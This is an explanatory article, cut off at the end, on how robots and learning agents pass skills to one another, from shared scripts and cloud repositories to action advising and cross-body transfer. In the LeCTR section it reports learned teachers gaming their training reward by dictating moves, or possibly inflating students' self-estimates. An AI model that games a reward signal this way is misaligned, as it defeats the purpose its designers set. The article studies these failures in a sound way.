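# Robots that learn from each other: how machines pass on skills, and how errors can spread with them

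## What it means for one machine to teach another

Robots and software agents can pass on what they have learned, so a machine can perform a task it has never practised. Scheutz's *Teach One, Teach All* describes a case from Tufts University with two robots named Cindy and Aandy. A medical kit with a handle lay on a table, and neither robot had a routine for picking it up. A human instructor told Cindy to put its hand above the kit with the palm up, close the hand and lift it, demonstrating the pose while speaking. Cindy's software assembled a script from that single lesson and, at the instructor's request, sent it to Aandy over the network. Aandy could then pick up the kit without a lesson of its own.

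The script that passed between the two robots listed only a few steps, in a form that did not depend on where this particular handle or the instructor's hand had been. Aandy already had the rest of what it needed. Both robots ran the same control software, could recognise a medical kit, and could carry out a step such as closing a hand. The same file would have been useless to a robot without a hand. Another pair of machines might have exchanged a video, a table of numbers or a whole neural network, each of which requires something different of the receiver.

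A robot's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, such as how to move the gripper given a camera image and a set of joint angles. The rule can be a table, a program or a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the machine improves its policy by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In *imitation learning*, it trains its policy to reproduce examples of the task done well. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, fits the policy to recorded pairs of observation and action. A *fleet* is a group of robots or agents that run the same or related policies and can share what they learn. A robot's *embodiment* is its particular body, including its joints, limits, sensors and grippers.

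*Peer teaching* means any transfer in which one machine's learning changes another machine's behaviour, directly or through a shared server. The teaching doesn't have to be intentional, so the term includes cases where one robot's log files end up in another robot's training data.

### Five things a machine can send

| Channel | Content | Who chooses it | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
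| Suggested action | One action for the situation the learner is in now | The adviser, the learner that requests help, or a rule that weighs both | Yes, move by move, though the reason for the move may stay hidden |
| Demonstration | A performance of the task for the learner to copy, live or recorded | The demonstrator, or whoever selects the recordings | Yes, by watching it |
| Recorded experience | Episodes, failures included, often with the rewards earned | Usually a software rule, such as "upload every attempt" | In principle, but a fleet soon records more than anyone can watch |
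| Model parameters | The numbers that make up a trained policy | The engineers or the server program that schedule the update | Hardly ever; a person can only test what the policy does |
| Written skill | Instructions or code for a task | The person or agent that writes the entry, then the agent that retrieves it | Yes |

Cindy's script belongs in the last row. The boundary between demonstrations and recorded experience is less obvious, because the same file can serve as either. A learner treats a demonstration as good behaviour to copy, so it also copies the demonstrator's bad habits. With recorded experience, the learner has to work out from the rewards which actions were worth taking, and a failed attempt can be as informative as a successful one.

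Besides skills and data, Scheutz lists the algorithms inside a robot's software components, their settings, and the way the components connect as things robots could share. Scheutz also envisages robots swapping in a better component while they are running. For the receiving robot, this resembles getting new model parameters. Its behaviour changes at once, without practice, and possibly in situations that nobody had in mind when they approved the swap.

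### Directly or through a server

Cindy sent its script directly to Aandy. Scheutz calls this active sharing, and contrasts it with passive sharing, in which a robot places information in a common store for others to find. Werfel (2026), in *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence*, points out that mobile robots, like ants, may meet once and never again. A server keeps information that could be lost if robots shared it only when they met. It also preserves a robot's knowledge after the robot breaks, and a new robot can download what its predecessors learned before it starts work. The drawback is that all the robots depend on the contents of one store.

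Most systems reported as "robots teaching robots" share information through a server, and in many of them a human gave the first demonstration. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Can Now Teach Each Other New Tricks* (2015) describes a well-known example. Researchers at Cornell University built an online game, TellMeDave, in which volunteers guided a PR2 research robot through a task while a learning algorithm connected the actions with everyday commands. According to Polhemus's *Slashdot And MIT Technology Review Cover A Brown/Cornell Collaboration* (2015), the task was to pick up mugs from a table and place them on overturned bowls. At Brown University, Stefanie Tellex then downloaded the information from the cloud and used it to train her Baxter, an industrial robot with a quite different body, as MIT Technology Review's *Robots that teach each other* (2016) recounts. Commands that specify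 the position of each joint do not match between two such bodies, as Robohub's *What's new in robotics this week?* (2015) explains, so the useful knowledge had to be more abstract than a record of joint movements.

The lesson therefore passed from human volunteers to an algorithm, then to a server, then to a researcher, and finally to Baxter. Baxter did perform a task using what the PR2 had learned. But this is evidence that a second machine can reuse a human lesson, which is a weaker result than two machines discovering something and passing it on by themselves. People still supply the first lesson in much newer work. Michigan Public (2026) describes a video in which single-arm robots watch a human instructor toss a ball, and quotes Gupta, one of the researchers, on how hard it still is to transfer such behaviour from humans to robots.

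### From simulated hunters to shared knowledge bases

An early controlled comparison was done entirely in simulation, without a human teacher. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether learners that communicate do better than an equal number that do not. The learners were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter could move up, down, left or right, and could see prey only within a limited field. It received a reward for a capture and a penalty for every move that did not result in one.

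Each hunter kept a table of values Q(x, a), its estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a after observing x. Suppose the action earned reward r and led to a new observation y. The hunter then corrected the entry:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β (r + γV(y) − Q(x, a))

V(y) is the highest value in the table for any action available at y. β sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The hunter favours actions with high entries, so the table determines its policy, and sharing the policy means sharing the table.

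Two hunters that updated one common table learned much faster than two that worked separately. Hunters also learned faster when they kept their own tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps, or when they sent each other the full episode after every capture and the partner replayed it as its own experience. Episodes from an expert hunter, programmed to take the shortest path to the prey, helped most. Every group eventually reached the same level as the independent hunters, which makes sense for a task that each hunter could master alone.

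Two of Tan's other results resemble problems that later arose with robots. Hunters could share a table only if they were of the same type, though hunters with different fields of view could still use each other's episodes if they could interpret them. Extra information also sometimes did harm. When two short-sighted hunters shared what they were seeing at the moment, training went worse than without sharing, because neither could stay near a prey long enough to guide the other to it. Their performance after training was no different. The worse training comes close to *negative transfer*, where shared knowledge leaves the receiver worse off than learning without it.

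Physical robots also posed a problem because most of their data depended on particular hardware. RoboEarth, a four-year European project that began in 2009, tried to get around this with a shared repository. According to CORDIS's *A new world wide web strictly for robots*, the repository could hold software components, maps, task knowledge and models for recognising objects. *The RoboEarth Language*, by Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, described the aim as "a web community by robots for robots". RoboEarth was an early project in *cloud robotics*, in which robots use remote computers and shared online data. Google formed a team for the field soon after RoboEarth began, according to Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud*.

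Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) explain in *A World Wide Web for Robots* how robots with different bodies could share a task. RoboEarth stored the task as a human-readable "action recipe". Serving a drink, for instance, breaks down into moving to the bottle, grasping it, moving to the bed and handing it over. Each step breaks down further into basic skills such as MoveTo, which every robot implements in its own way, so a robot with wheels that roll in any direction can follow the same recipe as one with an ordinary drive. Before execution, a reasoning program on the server can check whether the robot has the skills and sensors the recipe needs.

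One of the project's demonstrations tested Tan's shared table with physical robots. Soccer robots from Stuttgart and Eindhoven, with different wheels and different software, took turns searching a maze of 48 squares for a target. The first wandered at random until it found the target, updated its Q-table and uploaded it. Each later robot downloaded the latest table, used it to find its way and uploaded an improved version. After several rounds, all of them took the shortest path. The exchange worked across two kinds of robot, but Waibel and colleagues give no learning times for robots that explored the maze alone, so it is unclear how much time sharing saved.

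In another demonstration, the knowledge came from a machine's own measurements. A robot arm with precise sensors pulled at a cupboard door along a guessed path, measured how far the door forced it off that path, and refined its estimates of the door's radius and axis of rotation. The system stored these estimates with the description of the door. A service robot, whose poorer sensors would have struggled to produce them, downloaded the estimates and opened the door in a single pre-computed motion. It made no corrections along the way, so an error in the stored radius would have carried directly into the movement.

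RoboBrain, the project behind the mug-lifting Baxter, drew knowledge from many more sources. *RoboBrain* (Saxena, Jain and colleagues, 2014) describes a graph in which nodes stand for concepts (a word, an image, a grasp, a set of learned parameters) and edges for relations between them, such as "human can use mug". The graph held 44,347 nodes and 98,465 edges, drawn from robotics projects and from Internet sources such as Wikipedia and the image collection ImageNet. Because incoming knowledge "can sometimes be erroneous", each node and edge carries a probability that it is correct, based on how trusted its source is and on feedback from people, who can approve or disapprove an entry online. The system also stores the original inputs separately, so engineers can rebuild the graph after a failure or a malicious contribution.

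The evidence that this sharing improved robot performance was modest. In one experiment, RoboBrain chose between two algorithms for translating each spoken-style command into robot instructions. The combination scored 34.2 for how closely the instruction sequence matched the correct one, while the algorithms alone scored 31.7 and 23.7. It scored 24.2 for closeness in meaning, below the better algorithm's 27.0. Saxena and colleagues report an improvement over both algorithms, but this is true only on the first measure.

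### Whether learning from others is part of intelligence

In these projects, sharing is added to a robot that could in principle learn alone. Amanda Prorok, professor of collective intelligence and robotics at Cambridge, objects to that starting point. In *Extending robot minds through collective learning*, Prorok (2025) argues for a "mixture-of-robots", in which diverse, specialised machines learn and work together from the beginning. Gardner (2025) quotes her complaint that AI textbooks still present the standard problem as "a solitary machine confronting a non-social environment", and that roboticists define autonomy as freedom from dependencies.

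Prorok argues that each gain in the ability of a large general model takes a disproportionate increase in data, time and energy. Such models can also need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so they run on computers outside the robot and respond too slowly for control loops that must react many times a second. She also argues that some skills "can only be acquired through social learning in collectives", and that specialist models that train together get a better estimate of their own limits and therefore of when they need a partner.

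The argument depends mostly on the claim about skills, which is also harder to assess because Gardner's account gives no example of such a skill. Tan's experiment supports the claim in part. Sharing did not raise final performance when one hunter could catch the prey alone, but when two hunters had to close in together, those that could sense their partner ended up far ahead of those that could not. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, offers some further support. It cites work by Bettini and colleagues that found benefits from giving robots different policies, both in simulation and on physical robots, although on tasks whose requirements themselves differed. The survey also identifies a drawback of specialisation, which is that specialists often cannot stand in for one another as robots with the same abilities can.

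### The safety question

Robots that share skills can also share mistakes. Scheutz imagines two million connected service robots, each of which learns one item a day from a person. If they learn a thousand distinct items between them, every robot has access to all thousand on the same day. An unsafe way of handing over a knife would spread as fast as the other 999 lessons. Engineers call it *common-cause failure* when many machines fail together because they share one faulty part, such as a policy. *Contagion* is the spread of a behaviour from one agent to the next, where each new adopter can pass it on again. Waibel and colleagues expected in 2011 that a worldwide network for robots would worsen existing safety problems and create new ones, but judged these risks "currently dwarfed by the technical challenges". Those challenges also mostly kept one robot's mistakes from reaching others,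 and they offer less protection as engineers solve them.

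## Advice from one learning agent to another

In *action advising*, one agent (the teacher) sends only suggested actions to another (the student) while the student is learning a task by trial and error. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) required both agents to choose from the same set of actions, but allowed their learning algorithms and representations of the world to differ. They were motivated partly by robots, and argue in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* that a robot already working in a factory should be able to teach a new arrival from another manufacturer.

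Most of these teachers rely on Q-values, the estimates of long-run reward that Tan's hunters kept in their tables. Q(s, a) is the estimate for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. A Q-value of 10 for turning left therefore includes the rewards expected after the turn, and it is accurate only if the agent keeps following that policy. Advice often breaks this condition, because the student may return to its own policy one step later.

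When the student reaches a state, the teacher observes it, checks its own Q-values and decides whether to advise. If it does, the student takes the suggested action instead of its own, receives a reward, and updates its Q-value for that action as usual. Such learning algorithms already explore by trying occasional random actions, so Torrey and Taylor could treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". Advice changes which experiences the student has, but the rewards still determine what it learns from them. This gives the student some protection against bad suggestions, which it would lack if it copied the teacher's policy.

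The student's starting values also matter. If the student begins with high estimates for all untried actions, it will try each of them before it repeats an advised one. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their students with low estimates.

### Spending a limited budget

The teacher can give only a fixed number of suggestions. Torrey and Taylor set this limit mainly because they hoped eventually to teach humans, who have limited patience, but communication between machines can also be limited. Too much advice might even hinder a student that is very different from its teacher.

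Their central rule saves advice for the states where the choice of action matters most. The importance of a state is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The teacher advises when the importance of a state, I(s), reaches a threshold and some of the budget remains. Importance here is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values in that state. When a delivery robot is crossing an empty hall, the Q-values for its three possible moves might be 10, 9.5 and 9. The importance is only 1 because the moves are almost equally good. At the top of a staircase, the values might be 10, 2 and −50, so the importance is 60. With a threshold of 20, the teacher advises only at the stairs.

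Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, point out that this gap ignores the Q-values in between. A state with one disastrous action and several good ones can therefore be rated as important as a state whose values are evenly spread. They tried the variance and the average deviation of the Q-values instead, but neither made a significant difference in Pac-Man. The importance threshold for giving advice mattered more. At 250 the teacher advised so rarely that its student did little better than one without a teacher, while a very low threshold uses up most of the advice budget at the start.

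The main alternatives differ in how much the teacher has to know about the student:

| Rule | When the teacher advises | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | In the first states the student meets, until the budget runs out | None |
| Alternate | At regular intervals, until the budget runs out | None |
| Importance | When I(s) reaches the threshold | The teacher's Q-values |
| Mistake-correcting | In important states where the student is about to choose a different action | The student's announcement of its next action |
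| Predictive | As above, but based on a guess at the student's next action | A model of the student, trained on its recent moves |

Torrey and Taylor compared four of these rules, leaving out alternate advising, in Pac-Man, where the player collects points in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The player, ghosts and remaining pellets can be arranged in far too many ways to list in a table, so each agent calculated its Q-values as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet after a given move, and learned the weights. On their own, agents with 16 simple features reached about 2,600 points a game, and agents with seven features designed more carefully reached about 3,800. Random play earns about 250.

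Each teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, roughly half the moves in one well-played game. Without advice, its students would have needed 400 to 800 games to learn. When teacher and student both used the 16 features, students learned significantly faster under all four rules than through practice alone. Early advising helped a lot, importance advising helped slightly more, and mistake-correcting helped most. Predictive advising did as well as mistake-correcting, although it guessed the student's next move correctly only 79% of the time. With the seven features, early advising didn't help significantly, but the other three rules still did.

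These results are averages over at least 30 runs, but the comparison slightly favours the rules that use a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, while early advising had nothing to tune. They expected advice to affect only the speed of learning, since a student that practises for long enough should reach its own best performance anyway. That performance can be better than the teacher's, and some 16-feature teachers sped up the learning of seven-feature students that later outscored them.

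### Peers that learn to teach

In a fleet where every robot is still learning, there may be no expert to act as teacher. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for this case called LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement). Each of two teammates has a task policy for choosing its moves, a student policy for requesting advice and a teacher policy for giving it. The student policy uses the agent's current observation and Q-values to decide whether to ask for help. If it asks, the teammate's teacher policy receives the same information, along with the teammate's own Q-values for that situation, and either suggests an action or declines. Either agent can ask and advise at any time.

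Training alternates between two phases. The agents first learn the task from scratch, using their current advising policies. The advising policies are then trained, which requires a reward for good teaching. Omidshafiei and colleagues used a small repeated game to show why the obvious choice, the reward the team earns after an advised move, fails. The teachers learned to dictate the best move every time, which raised the team's reward, but the students performed poorly once they had to act alone.

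Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore tested six rewards meant to reflect the student's progress, such as the drop in its prediction error. The most successful, which was also one of the crudest, gives the advising policies 1 if the student's own estimate of its future reward is above a set threshold after the advice, and 0 otherwise. They suspect that the threshold filters out noise that spoiled the other measures.

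LeCTR was tested in two simulated grid worlds, Hallway and Room. In both, two agents that could see only their own positions earned a point by reaching opposite goals. The table gives the performance after training and the area under the learning curve, which is larger when agents learn faster or reach a higher level.

| Method | Hallway, final | Hallway, area | Room, final | Room, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
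| No teaching | 0.56 | 36 | 0.42 | 22 |
| Early advising | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Importance advising | 0.67 | 39 | 0.57 | 48 |
| LeCTR | 0.77 | 71 | 0.68 | 79 |

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the older methods with teachers they had already trained to expert level. Early advising still failed completely, probably because the students had so little chance to explore. But LeCTR's success depended heavily on the choice of reward. With any of the other five rewards, it scored between 0.13 and 0.25 in Hallway, well below agents that learned alone. The reward that worked best relies on the student's own estimate of its prospects, so advice that made the student overestimate them could earn the teacher as much reward as advice that taught it something.

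*Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HMAT (hierarchical multiagent teaching), which measures the student's progress more directly. HMAT was designed for students that use deep neural networks, which learn from random batches of stored experience. These batches mix the latest advice with older advice, so it is hard to tell which suggestion helped. After each episode of advice, HMAT makes a temporary copy of the agents' policies, trains the copy on that episode alone, and has it practise without a teacher. The reward the copy earns in this practice becomes the teacher's reward.

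HMAT also changes the content of the advice. Each agent has a manager policy, which sets a new sub-goal every few steps, and a worker policy, which chooses the movements to reach it. Teachers suggest sub-goals, so one piece of advice covers several steps.

Kim and colleagues tested HMAT on simulated box-pushing tasks in which a box moved only if two agents pushed it together. In the first task, which paired an experienced agent with a novice, the area under the learning curve was 458, compared with 427 for the same kind of agents without teaching. In the second, each agent had already learned to move a different box, so both had something to teach. The area was 5,032, compared with 4,288 without teaching.

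Agents with neither teaching nor the manager-worker structure scored 148 and 1,833, so the structure accounts for most of the improvement. Advice added less, and a hand-written rule for when to ask and answer came within about 7% of HMAT on both tasks. A system that learns how to teach can evidently also learn to teach badly. When Kim and colleagues applied LeCTR's training method to the same deep hierarchical agents, the areas fell to 265 and 2,820, well below those of hierarchical agents that received no advice.

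### When the advice is wrong

The importance rule uses the teacher's own Q-values, so it doesn't protect against a teacher that is confidently wrong. Suppose the teacher at the staircase has its values swapped, with 10 for the step over the edge and −50 for the safe move. The importance is still 60, so the teacher uses its advice here and tells the robot to step over the edge.

Taylor and colleagues tested a poor teacher in a simplified version of the game StarCraft. The student controlled a soldier with a gun against an enemy that always won at close range, so the best plan was to shoot from behind a barrier. The student lost 0.3 points with every step. Wandering for the full 1,000 steps scored −300, walking straight into the enemy and dying scored about −15, and killing it from cover scored about 20. The good teacher had trained for 500 episodes and averaged 16.2 points, while the poor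 one had trained for 200 and averaged −10.7. Each teacher could give 50 suggestions.

Students of the good teacher typically learned to kill the enemy from cover, while students of the poor teacher learned to get themselves killed quickly, which made the better plan much harder to discover. Even with the poor teacher, most of the advising rules earned more total reward than learning alone, because dying quickly loses less reward than wandering. An engineer who compared only the learning curves would have concluded that the poor teacher was helping.

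Choosing the agent with the highest score as the teacher doesn't guarantee good advice. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained six Pac-Man players that differed mainly in how they weighed later rewards against immediate ones. Each then advised beginners on every fourth move. The weakest player scored 2,493 points, compared with 3,634 for the strongest, but it was one of the two best teachers and helped every student it advised. In another pairing, the teacher and the student weighed later rewards identically, yet the student did significantly worse than it would have done alone, an effect called negative transfer.

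Fachantidis and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that a move's Q-value holds only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy afterward. A suggested move may begin a long plan that works only if the student completes it. A student that takes one step and then returns to its own short-sighted policy may do worse than if it had ignored the advice.

They recommend choosing teachers whose scores vary little relative to their average. The two best teachers did have the steadiest scores, but a larger comparison supports the advice only weakly. Among 30 teachers built in the same way, this relative variation had a correlation of −0.3 with the students' scores. The teachers' average scores had an equally strong correlation with the students' scores, at 0.3, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

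Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, worked out when a teacher should be expected to do harm. They measure *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with perfect behaviour. Let ρ be the teacher's regret divided by the regret of the student's own learning algorithm, and let β be the weight the student gives to the teacher's policy. The upper limit they prove for the student's regret is then proportional to

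1 − β + ρβ

With β at 0.5, a perfect teacher (ρ = 0) halves the limit, and a teacher with twice the student's regret (ρ = 2) raises it by half. Negative transfer begins when ρ exceeds 1, so even a competent teacher can hold back a student that would have done better alone.

In this theory, a bad teacher slows the student down but does not stop it from eventually finding the best behaviour, because the teacher's influence fades. The StarCraft result is less reassuring. The proof assumes a limited number of states and an algorithm that gradually builds a model of all of them, and the StarCraft students had no such model. A robot in a cluttered building is probably closer to the StarCraft students' situation than to the one in the proof.

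Zhan and colleagues also consider teachers that disagree. Their student asks every teacher for advice in each new state and stores the action that most of them recommend. Voting works well when teachers make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same data or from one another, they may make the same mistake, and the student will store the wrong action. LeCTR pairs only two agents, so a student never has to choose between teachers, though Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest voting, or a learned score for each teacher, as possible extensions.

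Advice that suits the teacher's body can also be wrong for the student's. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested a simple version of this in Room by rotating one agent's controls, so that it moved left on the command that moved its teammate up. Importance advising and mistake-correcting had been the strongest of the older methods when the controls matched, but here they fell to zero. Their teachers kept sending the commands that would have worked for themselves. LeCTR learned to allow for the difference and still performed best.

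### Asking for help and checking the reasons

One response to these failures is to let the student decide when it needs help. In a method that Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute to Clouse, the student asks for advice when its Q-values are too close together to indicate a best action. A beginner can have such close Q-values in almost every state, so it asks too often. In Hallway and Room, the method ended with a score of zero.

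Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base decisions about advice on how familiar a state is. They use random network distillation, in which an agent trains one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The match improves with each visit to a state, so a poor match indicates that the state is unfamiliar. This lets agents advise each other without fixed roles as teacher and student. The results in a simulated grid world were promising, but Ilhan and colleagues concluded only that the approach may be useful and needs further study.

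A student may also need to try good advice more than once. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* that an action that usually works can fail on the first attempt in an unpredictable environment. They let students reuse earlier suggestions, and report significantly better results than with methods that use each suggestion once. However, reuse could also keep a student following bad advice for longer.

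If a teacher explains its advice, the student can check whether the advice fits a new situation. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) propose a method in which engineers first convert the teacher's neural network into a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The teacher then sends each suggestion together with the answers that led to it. In a simulated rescue task, for example, the advice to clear a room might depend on whether there is rubble inside and whether a victim is trapped there. The student adds these conditions to its own tree, so it can apply the advice in new situations that meet them.

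The student rejects advice that depends on a feature missing from its own environment. It also relies on its own policy when it meets a feature that the teacher's environment lacked. Guo and colleagues report faster learning and better final results than with earlier methods, even with an imperfect teacher, although they averaged only three to five runs in most comparisons. The check can detect that the teacher learned in a different environment, but not that it drew the wrong conclusion from features both environments share.

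In *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023) have the teacher check whether its advice suits a student learning a different task. The teacher keeps its old estimate of how much reward to expect in each state, and updates a copy with the student's results in the new task. It advises only where the two estimates roughly agree. In one test, the teacher had learned to cross a grid without locked doors, and the student's grid had one. The estimates should diverge where the door made the teacher's route fail, and the advice should stop there. Campbell and colleagues report faster learning than when they copied the teacher's network and continued training it. However, a bad habit that earns equally little in both tasks would pass, because their check only tests whether the results are similar.

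Physical robots would be a harder test of these methods. Guo and colleagues present their method as a way for robots to share experience, but they tested it only in simulation, as did Omidshafiei and colleagues with LeCTR and Kim and colleagues with HMAT. LeCTR and HMAT improve their teachers by having students repeatedly relearn the task from scratch, which takes far longer on physical robots than in a simulator. Learning from rewards would also protect physical students less from bad advice. A simulated robot that follows bad advice down a staircase receives a reward of −50 and starts again, but a physical one may be too damaged to try again.

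## Copying a skill between robots with different bodies

Rotating one agent's controls in the Room experiment was enough to make its teammate's advice useless. Physical robots differ in many more ways, and the same joint commands can put two robots' hands in different places. Suppose a robot has a 40 cm upper arm and a 30 cm forearm. It holds its upper arm level and bends its elbow 90 degrees upward to reach a mug 40 cm in front of its shoulder and 30 cm above it. If a second robot has the two lengths swapped, the same joint angles put its hand 30 cm in front and 40 cm above, about 14 cm from the mug. To reach the mug with the same elbow bend, it has to tilt its upper arm about 16 degrees below level.

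After observing a behaviour, a learner must find actions that lead through corresponding subgoals using its own body, which may be quite different from the demonstrator's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn call this the *correspondence problem* in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. Dolphins that imitate people, for example, raise their tails when the trainer raises her legs. Whether a copy succeeds depends heavily on what counts as corresponding. If a demonstrator facing the learner raises her left arm, the learner could raise its own left arm or mirror her by raising its right. If she carefully unwraps a container to get the chocolate inside, tearing the paper may or may not count as a copy.

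Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as two sets of pairs. Φ pairs the states of one agent, including its surroundings, with states of the other. Ψ pairs their sequences of actions. The two sets must satisfy one condition:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ

Here xs is the state the first agent reaches when it starts in x and performs s, and yt is the state the second agent reaches when it starts in y and performs t. Matching actions from matching starting states must therefore end in matching states. If two states match when both agents have a hand at the mug, pairing the level upper arm with another level upper arm breaks this condition, and pairing it with the tilted one satisfies it. The definition pairs whole sequences because the learner may need several actions to match one of the demonstrator's. A correspondence can also be partial. For example, a robot that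 copies a wave doesn't need a rule for legs, and it may not have legs.

Many correspondences can meet this condition, so the learner also needs a measure d of how much its copy differs from the original. It then tries to make the total difference as small as possible:

Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), for i = 1 to k

The demonstrator's states and actions are yᵢ and tᵢ, the learner's are xᵢ and sᵢ, and k is the number of points at which d compares them. With k = 1, only the end result matters. If d ignores the states, only the actions matter. In one set of simulations, Nehaniv, Dautenhahn and Alissandrakis used chess pieces as the agents. A knight or bishop can only roughly imitate a queen's three-move zigzag, and its attempt looks very different depending on whether d compares the whole route or just the final square.

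### Path, effect or goal

For a robot that learns to lift a mug of tea onto a shelf, the main choices look like this:

| What the learner copies | In the mug example | What it works out for itself | What can go wrong in a new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | The gripper follows the same curve through space | Its joint angles | The arm cannot reach part of the curve |
| Effect | The mug rises and stays upright | How to hold the mug and move the gripper | The new grip is too weak |
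| Goal | The mug ends up on the shelf | Everything in between | The robot tilts the mug and spills the tea |

More kinds of robot can use a goal than a path, but a goal leaves out more of what the demonstrator did right. For example, people putting a full mug on a shelf keep it upright without thinking of this as part of the task, and an instruction that specifies only the shelf omits that requirement.

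Copying the gripper's path is a common strategy for arms with different joints, according to *Guided Learning from Demonstration for Robust Transferability* (2023). The recording keeps the gripper's position and orientation and discards the teacher's joint angles. The learner's software then calculates joint angles that reproduce the gripper's motion. In an experiment in *Coordinate Invariant User-Guided Constrained Path Planning* (2022), a person demonstrated pouring on a Panda, a single robot arm. The researchers used that path to plan a transfer task with different start and end positions for Baxter, a two-armed robot.

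Some arms can follow such a path more easily than others. Six numbers specify a gripper's position and orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one more than it needs. It can keep the gripper on the path while moving its elbow around an obstacle or away from a joint limit. An arm with six joints lacks this freedom, although it is often cheaper and can carry more for its weight. *Guided Learning from Demonstration for Robust Transferability* warns that a six-joint arm may need large joint changes between intermediate points on the path. The gripper can then appear to copy the motion faithfully while the elbow moves through space that the teacher's elbow never entered.

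Another option is to account for the robot's limits while recording the path. *FeasibleCap* (2026) uses a computer model of a particular robot to guide people, during a demonstration, toward movements that robot can make. This could make the recording less useful for other robots. A physical Realman RM75 arm successfully replayed 8 of 10 demonstrations recorded with guidance for the RM75, and 7 of 10 recorded with guidance for a different arm, the Franka Panda. A simulated Panda replayed 8 of 10 demonstrations recorded for the RM75. *FeasibleCap* describes the loss from changing bodies as slight, but a difference of one success in ten could easily be chance. Both robots are also single arms, so this was a much easier transfer than from a wheeled robot to a humanoid.

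*Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, focuses on reproducing the effect of a demonstration rather than the path of the movement. Their system, JABBERWOCKY, takes recordings of a human demonstrator and generates commands for different robots, using a choice of measures for how closely the effects match. Someone still has to choose the measure, and if it records only where a mug ends up, a robot that spills the drink can still score as a match.

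### Passing on the rules of a task

C-LEARN (short for Constraints Learning) passes on rules that a movement must obey. Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino developed it as a doctoral student at MIT, which announced the work in 2017. According to Discover's *The Robots That Teach Each Other*, the robot starts with a knowledge base about handling objects, including rules such as turning a door handle before pulling the door. A person then demonstrates a task once by clicking and dragging the limbs of a virtual robot. For the mug, one rule might be to keep it upright, which each robot could do with its own movements.

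Pérez-D'Arpino's team first taught several multi-step tasks to Optimus, a two-armed bomb-disposal robot on wheels. They then transferred its knowledge base and the steps of the tasks to a virtual version of Atlas, a humanoid about six feet tall. Optimus didn't need to keep itself from falling over, so its training hadn't covered balance. Atlas combined the transferred knowledge with its own rules for staying upright, and completed tasks that people had demonstrated only to Optimus.

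This transfer shows that the same task rules can work for two very different bodies, at least in simulation. As with the PR2 and Baxter, though, the transfer needed people to do part of the work, which Discover calls "hefty intervention from a human". The robots also couldn't deviate from the demonstrated steps. The missing information about balance illustrates a general problem with peer teaching. A teacher's lessons are unlikely to cover dangers that its own body never faces, so someone has to identify those dangers for the receiving robot.

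### Building a robot's limits into the skill

Gupta, Salunkhe and Billard, of the Swiss university EPFL, address the receiving robot's mechanical limits more systematically with a method they call *kinematic intelligence*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2026. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026) describes how the researchers first used motion capture to record people placing, pushing and throwing objects. They then converted each recording into a general movement strategy not tied to any particular robot.

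The Debrief's *Robots Are Learning Complex Tasks by Watching Humans and Other Robots* quotes the researchers' term for this strategy, a "globally stable dynamical system". Such a system assigns a direction and speed to every position so that the robot reaches the target from any starting point. If someone knocks the robot off course, it can continue from where it is without first returning to the recorded path.

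The researchers also classified robot designs by how far their joints can move and which positions they must avoid. They started with arms that have three rotating joints, which they describe as the building blocks of many commercial robots. The positions to avoid include *singularities*, poses in which an arm can't move its hand in some direction. A person's arm is in one when the elbow is completely straight, because the hand can't go any farther out. Near a singularity, even a slow movement of the hand can require a joint to turn very fast.

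The software uses the classification to fit the general strategy to each robot. Gupta and colleagues built the limits into the policy from the start. With a method that copies a path first, researchers may find out only later that the arm cannot follow it. In the main demonstration, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then reproduced the sequence, each performing different steps, and the system still worked when the researchers reassigned the steps.

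A human demonstrated the skill in the tests that The Debrief and EPFL describe, although The Debrief's headline mentions robots watching other robots and its article says one robot could watch another perform a skill and adapt it. EPFL calls the results safe and reliable but gives no success rates. The safety it describes concerns each robot's own mechanical limits, such as its joint limits, and staying within them would not prevent a robot from throwing the block at someone.

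### One model for many bodies

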